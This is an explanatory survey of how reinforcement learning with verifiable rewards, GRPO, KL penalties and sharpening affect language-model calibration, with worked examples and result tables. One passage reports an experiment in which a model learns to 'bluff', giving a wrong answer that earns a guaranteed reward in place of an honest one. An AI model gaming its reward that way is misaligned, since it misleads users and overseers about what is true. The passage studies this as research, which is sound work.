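Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the model's KL divergence from the starting model. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) writes out the known formula for the best model under this objective. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1.

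Suppose the model starts out calibrated, with 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. Because it can't tell the questions apart, what counts is each answer's average reward, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The odds of A become

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.6\,e^{0.6/\beta}}{0.4\,e^{0.4/\beta}} = 1.5\,e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.1, so the probability of A settles at 0.92 and the confidence gap is 0.32. Raising the starting probabilities to the power 5.9 would have the same effect.

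The exponential is above 1 for every finite β, so a penalty can reduce the move away from 0.6 but cannot prevent it. Limiting the move to 0.05 takes a β of about 0.94, nearly as large as the reward for a right answer. With β = 0.01, A's probability is about one billionth below 1. Some papers use no penalty, including *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026).

### When the model can learn the difference

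Now suppose the questions contain a clue that separates the 60 from the 40, and the model learns to use it. Always answering A on the first group and B on the second then gives both the highest average reward and the lowest log loss. A model that does this is certain and always right, so it is calibrated. Even with the penalty at β = 0.1, the model's probability for the right answer ends above 0.999 in both groups, including the one where it started at only 0.4.

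Most clues are less reliable. If one points to the right answer on 90 of the 100 questions, log loss is lowest when the model follows it with 90% confidence, but the reward is highest when the model follows it every time. That leaves a gap of 0.1 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. In general, the gap at the reward's maximum is the share of questions the model would still get wrong after using everything it can learn.

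A model can also tell questions apart by memorising them, but this only works for questions in the training set. A model that has memorised all 100 answers is certain and right on those questions, but it could be just as certain on new questions of the same kind while getting 40% of them wrong.

A model can also put nearly all its probability on one answer, A, before it has learned to tell A questions from B questions. In GRPO, a group of samples that are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal. Once A has a probability of 0.99, only 8% of groups of eight samples contain a B, so the B questions seldom produce an update.

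In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran an experiment in which this timing decided the outcome. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The answer "derivable" earned a fixed reward, even without a proof. The answer "underivable" earned a larger reward, but only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. When the statement didn't follow, "derivable" was therefore a wrong answer with a guaranteed reward, which they call a bluff. They also trained the same model with a lottery that ignored the list and gave the reward for "underivable" at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected rewards were the same at the start, but under the lottery a better list didn't increase the reward.

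Bottman and Oblomkov first set the rewards so that an honest answer earned 5% less than a bluff on average. In all four runs with the checker, the share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. With the checker, the share of acceptable lists had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough for honest answers to earn more than bluffs. But when an honest answer started out earning 20% less than a bluff, the checked runs collapsed too, because honest attempts became rare before the model could improve at them. Bottman and Oblomkov built the flaw into this reward on purpose and did not measure calibration, but their result shows that a model may fail to learn a learnable distinction if it stops sampling one of the answers too early.

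### Task reward compared with pure sharpening

RLVR and pure sharpening differ most when a model initially favours the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Sharpening with α = 4 lowers the right answer's probability to 0.16. Rewarding the right answer raises its probability, provided the model samples it often enough and can distinguish the question from others with different answers.

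Training without an answer key is closer to sharpening. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that one common type of reward derived from a model's own probabilities directly reinforces responses that were already likely. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), whether such training helps or hurts depends on whether the model's initial majority answer is right. This training often improves a model at first and then makes it collapse.

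*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two directly by training three small instruction-tuned models with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and changing only the objective. One version rewarded right answers. Another rewarded a response's log probability under the starting model, so the expected reward is highest when the model always gives the response the starting model found most likely. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were right on MATH500 and on problems from two harder competitions.

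| Model and test | Start | Task reward, end of training | Sharpening, best checkpoint | Sharpening, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 13.6 | 4.9 |

Sharpening helped all three models at first, but then their performance collapsed. The optimiser was working properly, since the sharpening reward kept rising throughout. The collapse happened because the reward's optimum favours very short responses, as it did for the base model that Talwar and colleagues trained. It disappeared when Mittal and colleagues computed the log probability over a fixed number of tokens. Sharpening then ended at 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and 44.5% for Llama on MATH500, compared with 65.8% and 50.6% for the task reward. On a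 second set of mathematics problems, the sharpened Llama model was slightly ahead, at 18.3% against 17.3%. Response length therefore explains much of the large difference in the table, but the task reward still has a moderate advantage on most tests.

Mittal and colleagues also tried sharpening without training, using Karan and Du's sampler. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.8% on MATH500, nearly as good as with the task reward. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 27.6%, below the 29.5% from ordinary sampling. They conclude that this kind of sharpening fails on harder problems, but their control gives reason to doubt that. At α = 1 the sampler should reproduce the starting model, yet it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024 and 47.7% on MATH500, seven and eleven points too low. Something in the sampling setup evidently lowers accuracy, and sharpening improved on the α = 1 results on both tests.

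Another set of runs added a task reward for right answers to a penalty for leaving the sharpened distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B with α = 4, accuracy on MATH500 was 19.8% with no task reward and 65.6% when the task reward had the greatest weight, so a strong enough task reward overcame the severe harm that sharpening did on its own.

The task reward also preserved or increased the variety of right answers. Pass@16 rose from 87.5% to 87.9% for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, and from 45.6% to 66.7% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't establish that the trained models were calibrated. They do show that the task reward raises accuracy more reliably than sharpening does, and a concentrated model must be accurate to be calibrated.

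### Whether every optimum is a single reasoning chain

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR, and supports this with measurements and a proposition. According to the proposition, if training doesn't explicitly reward entropy, any model that maximises expected accuracy on a question puts all its probability on one correct response.

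Their proof treats the problem as a linear programme. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of the correct responses, so it is a linear function of those probabilities. The possible distributions form a shape with flat sides, a triangle with three responses, and at each corner one response has all the probability. A linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, and here it does so at a corner where that response is correct.

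This proves that a single-chain optimum exists, but other points can be equally good. In the triangle, if two of the three responses are correct, the whole edge between their corners has an expected accuracy of 1. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct chains gets the same expected reward as one that always uses the first. Ma and colleagues note in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses reaches the same optimal value, and that only optima at corners have to be single chains. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that a collapsed model, a uniform spread over all correct responses, and any mixture in between are all global optima.

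All of these optima give the right answer to the training question with probability 1, so none is overconfident there. If a question has a single right answer, the number of chains doesn't affect how often each answer appears.

Ma and colleagues also argue that because a model's scores change continuously with its input, near-certainty on a training question carries over to very similar questions, some of which have different answers. This second argument does not rely on the single-chain claim and is more convincing. It does not establish how much overconfidence results, because that depends on how well the model has learned to distinguish between such similar questions.

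In practice, training tends to narrow the range of correct responses, even though the objective doesn't require it. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that, with a KL penalty, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Their ratios would therefore stay the same, so two correct chains that start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would remain three to one.

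Lochab and colleagues attribute the narrowing to sampling. In a group of 16 samples, the chain with probability 0.3 appears 4.8 times on average and the chain with probability 0.1 appears 1.6 times. Each appearance gets the same reward, so the more common chain gets three times the reinforcement. This widens the ratio between them, and the difference in reinforcement is larger in the next round. A correct chain whose probability has fallen to 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups and gets no reinforcement from them. Lochab and colleagues also simulated a small model with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. Nearly all the probability ended up on whichever correct output was most likely at the start.

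d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found the same tendency in language models. They built a set of tasks with several correct solutions each, such as colouring a graph so that no neighbours match, and a checker that identifies which solution a response contains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task, and the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the programming tasks, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and after training with one of the algorithms it did so on as few as 22.

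This narrowing makes a model's answers less varied without making it overconfident. d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave 128 graph-colouring problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. If the model had split its answers evenly between two valid colourings, each would have had an answer frequency of 0.5 despite always being correct, so the more varied model would be underconfident by that measure.

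### A proper reward that GRPO distorts

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that standard GRPO makes models overconfident even when the right-or-wrong reward is replaced with a proper scoring rule applied to the model's stated probability.

In this setup, a model forecasts the probability *p̂* of a yes-or-no event. The reward is log *p̂* if the event happens and log(1 − *p̂*) if it doesn't, so the expected reward is highest when *p̂* equals the true probability. GRPO draws several forecasts for the same event, scores them all against the same outcome, and subtracts the group's average reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, and this division causes the bias.

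Suppose the true probability is 0.6, and half of a group forecasts 0.6 while the other half forecasts 0.7. The table shows how much higher the reward is for 0.7 than for 0.6.

| Outcome | Chance | Lead of 0.7, raw log score | Lead of 0.7, after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | log(0.7/0.6) = +0.154 | +2 |
| No | 0.4 | log(0.3/0.4) = −0.288 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.023 | +0.4 |

The raw score correctly favours a forecast of 0.6 over 0.7. The 0.7 forecast scores higher more often, but when it scores lower, the margin is larger. When the two forecasts appear in equal numbers, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between their rewards, so dividing by it makes every margin 2. The divided reward therefore favours 0.7, which scores higher 60% of the time.

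By the same reasoning, a forecast of 0.99 also beats 0.6 by an average of 0.4 after division, although its raw score is worse by 1.18. The higher of two forecasts scores better whenever the event happens, so training pushes the model toward the highest forecast available. If the event's true probability is below 0.5, training pushes the model toward the lowest.

For groups with many different forecasts, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation. If *p* is the true probability, the expected score that GRPO assigns to a forecast is

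$$\frac{p\,\bigl(\log\hat p-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon},$$

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it doesn't, and ε is a small constant. Without the two denominators, this would be the correct score. While forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the denominators are equal and do no harm. Once the forecasts gather above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for being confident in an event that doesn't happen. The forecasts then move higher and the imbalance grows. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score.

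The first test of this used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A table of adjustable probabilities over 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, stood in for the language model. GRPO pushed the forecasts to 0.99 in every category with a true probability above 0.5, and to 0.01 in every category below it. The resulting ECE was 0.239. This is about what we should expect from such forecasts, since probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99.

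Three other algorithms stayed calibrated:

- GRPO without the division had an ECE of 0.002.
- RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group, also had an ECE of 0.002.
- PPO, which trains a second model to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, had an ECE of 0.005.

For all four algorithms, the outcome forecast as more likely occurred about 75% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. But GRPO had a lower AUROC (0.75, against 0.82 for the others) because, after training, its forecast was the same whether an event's probability was 0.55 or 0.95.

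The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biological data. The model read the name of a gene and a description of a cell trait, reasoned about them, and forecast the chance that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the trait. On genes left out of training, GRPO had an ECE of 0.292, while the other three algorithms had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.040. All four had an accuracy of 67% or 68%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GRPO. Its reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the late checkpoint that was best for the other algorithms, to see where its forecasts would end up. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced the error, though the simulation suggests that the forecasts would still have been becoming less calibrated.

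*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), which trains models on proper scores with a related method, also recommends comparing each reward with the average of the others and leaving out the division. Bottman and Oblomkov left the division out of their experiments too. They calculate that in one setting, including it would have lowered the reward at which honest answers beat bluffs from 1.3 times the bluff's reward to 1.0 times, even though an honest attempt succeeded only 77% of the time.

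Leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes a proper reward work as intended, but it doesn't fix a right-or-wrong reward. REINFORCE never does this division, and in the 60-to-40 example it still trains the model to give answer A a probability of 1.

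## How often repeated answers are right, before and after training

In theory, RLVR makes a model overconfident on questions it can't tell apart and otherwise leaves it calibrated. Real models face both kinds of question, so the net effect has to be measured. Answer frequency is the most direct evidence because it is what sharpening changes.

### Measuring answer frequency

For up to 10,000 questions per dataset, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Text matching was enough to group the mathematics answers. For factual questions, they used a second language model to check whether two answers agreed, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as one.

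In this procedure, drawing fewer samples or lowering the temperature can make a model look more confident than it is. If two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one makes up an average of 56% of 50 samples, but 62% of ten samples. Lowering the temperature is itself a form of sharpening. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, it appears in about 77% of samples at temperature 0.7. Poor grouping makes the model look less confident, because it splits one answer into several and lowers the largest share.

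### Why learning to predict text can calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues explain how minimising log loss could lead a base model to give its answers at the right frequencies, even though nobody trains it specifically to do that.

Suppose a model's plurality answer has a share of 0.70 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would lower its log loss: whenever the plurality share is 0.70, multiply the probability of every response that reaches the plurality answer by the same factor, and rescale. Write the factor as $e^{\tau}$, the confidence as *p* and the accuracy as *A*. The rule lowers the average log loss by

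$$A\tau-\log\bigl(1-p+p\,e^{\tau}\bigr).$$

At τ = 0 this expression is zero and its slope is *A* − *p*. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. If the two are equal, no value of τ helps. In the example, the best factor is 0.64, which reduces the share to 0.60 and the log loss by 0.023 per question.

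Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping responses, a model's plurality answers are calibrated if and only if no rule of this kind would lower its log loss. They also prove that a model close to this optimum is close to calibrated. For example, if the best such rule would lower log loss by no more than 0.005, the calibration error is at most 0.05.

The theorem doesn't establish that real models reach this optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues instead rely on an informal assumption that training a base model leaves no improvement that would be easy for the model to learn. They support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements and with experiments.

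Whether the improvement is easy to learn depends on whether the model can anticipate its own answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start applying the rule at the first token. The correct adjustment multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g,$$

where *g* is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end in the plurality answer. To choose τ, the model also needs to know the plurality answer's overall share before it has written anything. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. A model can plausibly do this for the capital of France. It usually can't for a problem that takes a page of working, since the answer depends on how the working turns out.

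The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that calibration can break when a model reasons before answering, because reasoning makes the answer hard to foresee, or when it is trained on an objective other than log loss, as in RLVR. The theory doesn't rule out that a model trained this way happens to be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict, directly from the question, the answers that the original model would eventually reach. They used grade-school word problems and three styles of response. The model was well calibrated where the added weights learned its answer distribution well, and poorly calibrated where they learned it badly, mainly when the model reasoned before answering. This is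 a correlation over 15 cases on one dataset, but the training used no answer key, so information about which answers were correct could not have leaked into it.

### Which models are calibrated

The main experiment comprised over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems;
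- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mainly competition-level mathematics;
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions;
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Every prompt included five worked examples. The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and style | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 | TriviaQA and SimpleQA |
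|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | calibrated | calibrated | calibrated |
| Base, reasoning first | underconfident | underconfident | not tested |
| Instruction-tuned, direct answer | often overconfident | often overconfident | often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, reasoning first | underconfident | overconfident | not tested |

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Neither model size nor accuracy made much difference to calibration. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered directly, so the subject can't explain why they were miscalibrated when they reasoned.

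Base models that reason are underconfident because many of their chains go wrong in different ways. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Sharpening helps such a model by raising its confidence towards its accuracy.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were overconfident on one of the two mathematics sets and underconfident on the other. This pattern would appear if post-training made models repeat the same answer more often on both sets, but their most common answers were right much less often on the harder set. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the tuned models differ from the base models in many other ways.

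A comparison of three related models comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second was a version of Zephyr trained with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on example responses. The third had the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning, which kept log loss as the objective, therefore didn't damage calibration much. The comparison supports the theory, but it covers only one family of models, and it doesn't test RLVR because DPO has no automatic check of answers.

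The other evaluations don't isolate the effect of RLVR either. The instruction-tuned group includes Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and phi-4, and Nakkiran and colleagues describe post-training in general as using human preferences, DPO or RLVR. They don't report which of their models had RLVR or compare a model just before and just after it. Their results are strong evidence that base models start out calibrated when they answer directly, but only indirect evidence about RLVR.

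### Before and after RLVR

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They trained five instruction-tuned models with GRPO on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer typically requires combining facts from two articles. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and three other sets of factual questions. The models could not see the articles and were prompted to answer directly, without explanation, so the tests mostly measured recall.

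Their confidence score also groups repeated answers, but it uses $e^{-H}$, where *H* is the entropy of the groups, instead of the plurality share. They compute it from 16 responses and compare it with the share of those responses that are right. If a calibrated model gives two answers with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, the score is 0.54, but its sampled answers would be right 58% of the time. A calibrated model therefore looks slightly underconfident on this score. They sample at a temperature of 0.7, which raises confidence, but they do so both before and after training.

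The table shows each figure before and after RLVR. The last column is the average over the three sets the models had not trained on.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.188 → 0.308 | 0.295 → 0.257 | 0.132 → 0.162 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.236 → 0.255 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.244 → 0.243 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.246 → 0.307 | 0.256 → 0.253 | 0.182 → 0.190 |
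| Qwen3-14B | 0.240 → 0.290 | 0.353 → 0.322 | 0.247 → 0.261 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.239 → 0.312 | 0.270 → 0.226 | 0.171 → 0.174 |

On HotpotQA, accuracy rose and calibration error fell in all five models. On the other sets, average accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and calibration error rose in four of the five models. One would expect this if training taught the models something about HotpotQA questions but also made them more consistent on questions where they had learned nothing new. But most of the changes are small, and with 1,000 questions per set, differences of a few thousandths mean little. Only Llama's 0.03 increase in calibration error on the other sets stands out.

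Yu, Niu and colleagues measured much less damage to calibration from RLVR than they imply by presenting their work as a remedy for it. The models were already badly calibrated before RLVR, and RLVR left most of the error in place. For Qwen2.5-7B, where they plot accuracy against confidence, the error was clearly overconfidence both before and after training.

They also ran a test closer to how reasoning models work. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the relevant passages mixed with irrelevant ones and asked it to reason step by step. They trained it on HotpotQA in this format and tested it on HotpotQA and two other datasets that require combining facts, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

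| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.673 → 0.777 | 0.075 → 0.071 |
| MuSiQue | 0.331 → 0.448 | 0.157 → 0.061 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.487 → 0.586 | 0.191 → 0.149 |

Here RLVR improved accuracy and calibration on all three sets, including the two not used in training. Calibration probably improved because accuracy rose more than confidence. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level on MuSiQue, as it was in the recall test, then its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 0.49 before training and 0.51 after, so confidence rose by about 2 points while accuracy rose by 12.

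This result covers one model and a fairly short training run, but it is a clear case of RLVR reducing calibration error on a reasoning task. It also fits the theory of the training reward, because the passages contain the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, a model in the recall test can't work out a fact it never learned.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite change on competition mathematics when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, with eight samples per problem. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though training improved accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a change of 0.05 is weak evidence. They report the measure for the model's "predicted confidence", so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for answer frequency.

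Training can also change which answer is the plurality answer. This happens even in majority-vote training, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own plurality answer and uses no answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that on problems left out of this training, right answers replaced wrong plurality answers about three times as often as redrawing the samples would produce by chance. The result is surprising because, on any single problem, the reward can only strengthen the answer that is already most common.

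The explanation given there is that training adds up the updates from many problems and applies them to the same weights. In five models, after correction for sampling noise, the combined update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers. Learning from problems where the majority answer is right can therefore fix a model's answers to problems where the majority is wrong. Raising probabilities to a power can't do this, because it treats each question separately. So the accuracy of the top answer can rise along with confidence during training, whereas it stayed fixed in the two-answer examples.

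### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

RLVR gives every wrong response a reward of zero, whether or not they agree with each other. A model can therefore settle on one wrong answer and repeat it as consistently as a right one. Yu, Niu and colleagues change this with Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR).

CSR adds a bonus to the usual reward for a right answer. For a right response, the bonus is the share of the other responses in its group that agree with it. For a wrong response, it is the share that disagree. Suppose a group of eight contains three right responses, four that give the same wrong answer and one that gives a different wrong answer. With equal weight on the two parts of the reward, the totals are:

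| Response | Reward for being right | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (three responses) | 1 | 2/7 | 1.29 |
| Common wrong answer (four) | 0 | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Lone wrong answer (one) | 0 | 7/7 | 1.00 |

Right responses still do best, but a wrong answer that many responses share now does worse than one that appears only once. Training should therefore concentrate responses on the right answer and spread the remaining errors across many different answers, so that agreement among responses becomes evidence that their answer is right.

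The bonus can't replace the reward for right answers. When Yu, Niu and colleagues trained Llama on the bonus alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 questions, because a model that is usually wrong can get the bonus by never giving the same answer twice. The weight on the bonus also matters in the full method. If one response is right and seven are wrong in seven different ways, the right one gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets a reward equal to the bonus's weight. Yu, Niu and colleagues start with a weight of 0.8, so that a lone right answer still gets the highest reward early in training, and raise it to 1.2 as right answers become more common.

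The method reduced calibration error substantially in the recall test. The table gives averages over all four sets for the three smaller models.

| Model | ECE before training | ECE after RLVR | ECE after CSR | AUROC after RLVR | AUROC after CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

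CSR's average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of RLVR's for each model. The gap was larger on HotpotQA, where CSR raised Llama's accuracy to 0.270, compared with 0.308 for RLVR.

The improvement doesn't depend much on how one estimates confidence from the samples. Yu, Niu and colleagues applied four other scores to the same responses, some based only on how many words two answers share. CSR had a lower average ECE and a higher average AUROC than both the starting model and RLVR in 23 of 24 comparisons. The advantage was much smaller when the model had passages to reason from, with an average ECE of 0.141 before training, 0.094 after RLVR and 0.085 after CSR.

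Despite its name, CSR doesn't reward calibration the way a proper scoring rule does. In the earlier example, the model can't tell 100 questions apart, and A is right on 60 and B on 40. On average, a right response agrees with the share of the other responses that are right, and a wrong response disagrees with that same share. Both therefore earn the same bonus. Only the ordinary reward differs between them, so training still pushes the probability of A to 1.

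With more than two possible answers, the bonus does help. If an answer is right on a fraction *f* of the questions and the model gives it with probability *p*, then at equal weights its expected reward is

$$f(1+p)+(1-f)(1-p)=1+(2f-1)\,p.$$

Giving an answer more often raises the reward if the answer is right more than half the time and lowers it if the answer is right less than half the time. In the first case, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

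Suppose three answers are right on 40, 30 and 30 of the 100 questions. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training settles at probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, where each answer has an expected reward of 0.9. Confidence in the top answer then exceeds its accuracy by 0.10, compared with 0.60 under the plain reward. This may be why CSR worked so well on recall questions, since the models got most HotpotQA questions wrong and many wrong answers were possible.

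### Agreement among repeated runs of an agent

Agreement among repeated answers is also both useful and miscalibrated in more capable models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as agents that could take several actions, using tools to search for articles, retrieve them and submit an answer. Each model attempted each of 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta measured a model's confidence in an answer by how often the model gave it across the ten runs.

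| Model | Accuracy of a single run | ECE of agreement | Questions where three runs agree | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 0.148 | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 0.153 | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 0.090 | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 0.172 | 64.7% | 73.4% |

For three of the models, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points. For Gemini it made almost no difference, even though Gemini's runs agreed most often. Llama had the lowest calibration error but also the most varied behavior, averaging 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs, compared with 2.3 for Claude.

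The rate of agreement between runs gives some indication of whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, which the ECE figures don't show. If GPT-5's plurality answer had a share of 0.82 on every question, three runs would all give it about 55% of the time. Variation between questions can only lower the average share that fits this rate, so GPT-5's average confidence was probably no higher than about 0.82. Its plurality answers were right on 80.5% of questions, so its average confidence was probably at most slightly above its accuracy. An ECE of 0.153 therefore suggests that GPT-5 was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. The same calculation puts Gemini's average confidence at up to 0.86, compared with an accuracy of 72%, so Gemini could have been much more overconfident.

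These four models differ in size, training data and much else, and Mehta didn't test any of them at an earlier stage of training, so the figures can't show what RLVR did to their calibration. The small number of runs and the low temperature also inflate the measured agreement somewhat.

The marking rule affects measured accuracy even more. Claude scored 81.5% when Mehta counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, but 43.6% when the two had to match exactly. Even the looser rule rejected some correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference was "Pasek & Paul". If the model gives such an answer in all ten runs, the answer is counted as a confident error.

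## Why token probabilities overstate certainty after reasoning

Measuring how often a model gives each answer takes dozens of samples, so many researchers instead estimate its confidence from the token probabilities of a single response. But the probability of the answer token depends on the one chain of reasoning the model wrote, while answer frequency averages over all the chains it might write.

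In the earlier example, the model's chains reach 42 in 60 cases out of 100 and 36 in the other 40. If each finished chain gives its own answer a token probability of 0.99, the model answers 42 with probability 0.598. The entropy of its answers is 0.67 nats, but only 0.06 nats remain by the time the model reaches the answer token. The choice of chain accounts for the other 92% of the entropy.

A token probability of 0.99 can be an accurate prediction of what the model will write next, but it is a mistake to read it as the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the more common answer is right on 59.8% of such questions and the other answer is right on the rest. The model is then perfectly calibrated by answer frequency. But a single sampled response is right 52% of the time, while its answer token has an average probability of 0.98. Measured by token probability, the model is overconfident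 by 46 percentage points.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gives another quantity. If the tokens of a 1,000-token response have a geometric mean probability of 0.98, the probability of that exact text is 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about 1.7 in a billion. The same response can also have an answer frequency of 0.6 without contradiction.

### The answer token repeats the chain's conclusion

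Yaldiz and colleagues found near-certain answer tokens in three Qwen3 models before training them further, but these models may already have picked up the effects of reinforcement learning from larger Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained models of these sizes to imitate the outputs, and then the token probabilities, of larger models that had been through reinforcement learning.

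To test what the answer token depends on, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced each reasoning chain with one that had led to a different label on another question in the same dataset. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and the new answer token again had a probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the answer token merely restates the chain's conclusion.

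However, a borrowed chain is an unusual input and may explicitly state the new label. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied the effect with the models' own chains in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They asked vision-language models questions about images and compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. The probability of the chosen answer tended to rise after reasoning, whether or not the answer was right.

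The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random. The table gives this ratio for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answering directly, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason.

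| Test | Answer probability: direct → prompted → trained | Agreement among ten samples: direct → prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 0.43 → 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.35 → 0.68 → 0.77 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | 0.53 → 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.50 |
| University-level problems | 0.45 → 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.11 → 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.53 → 0.26 → 0.22 |

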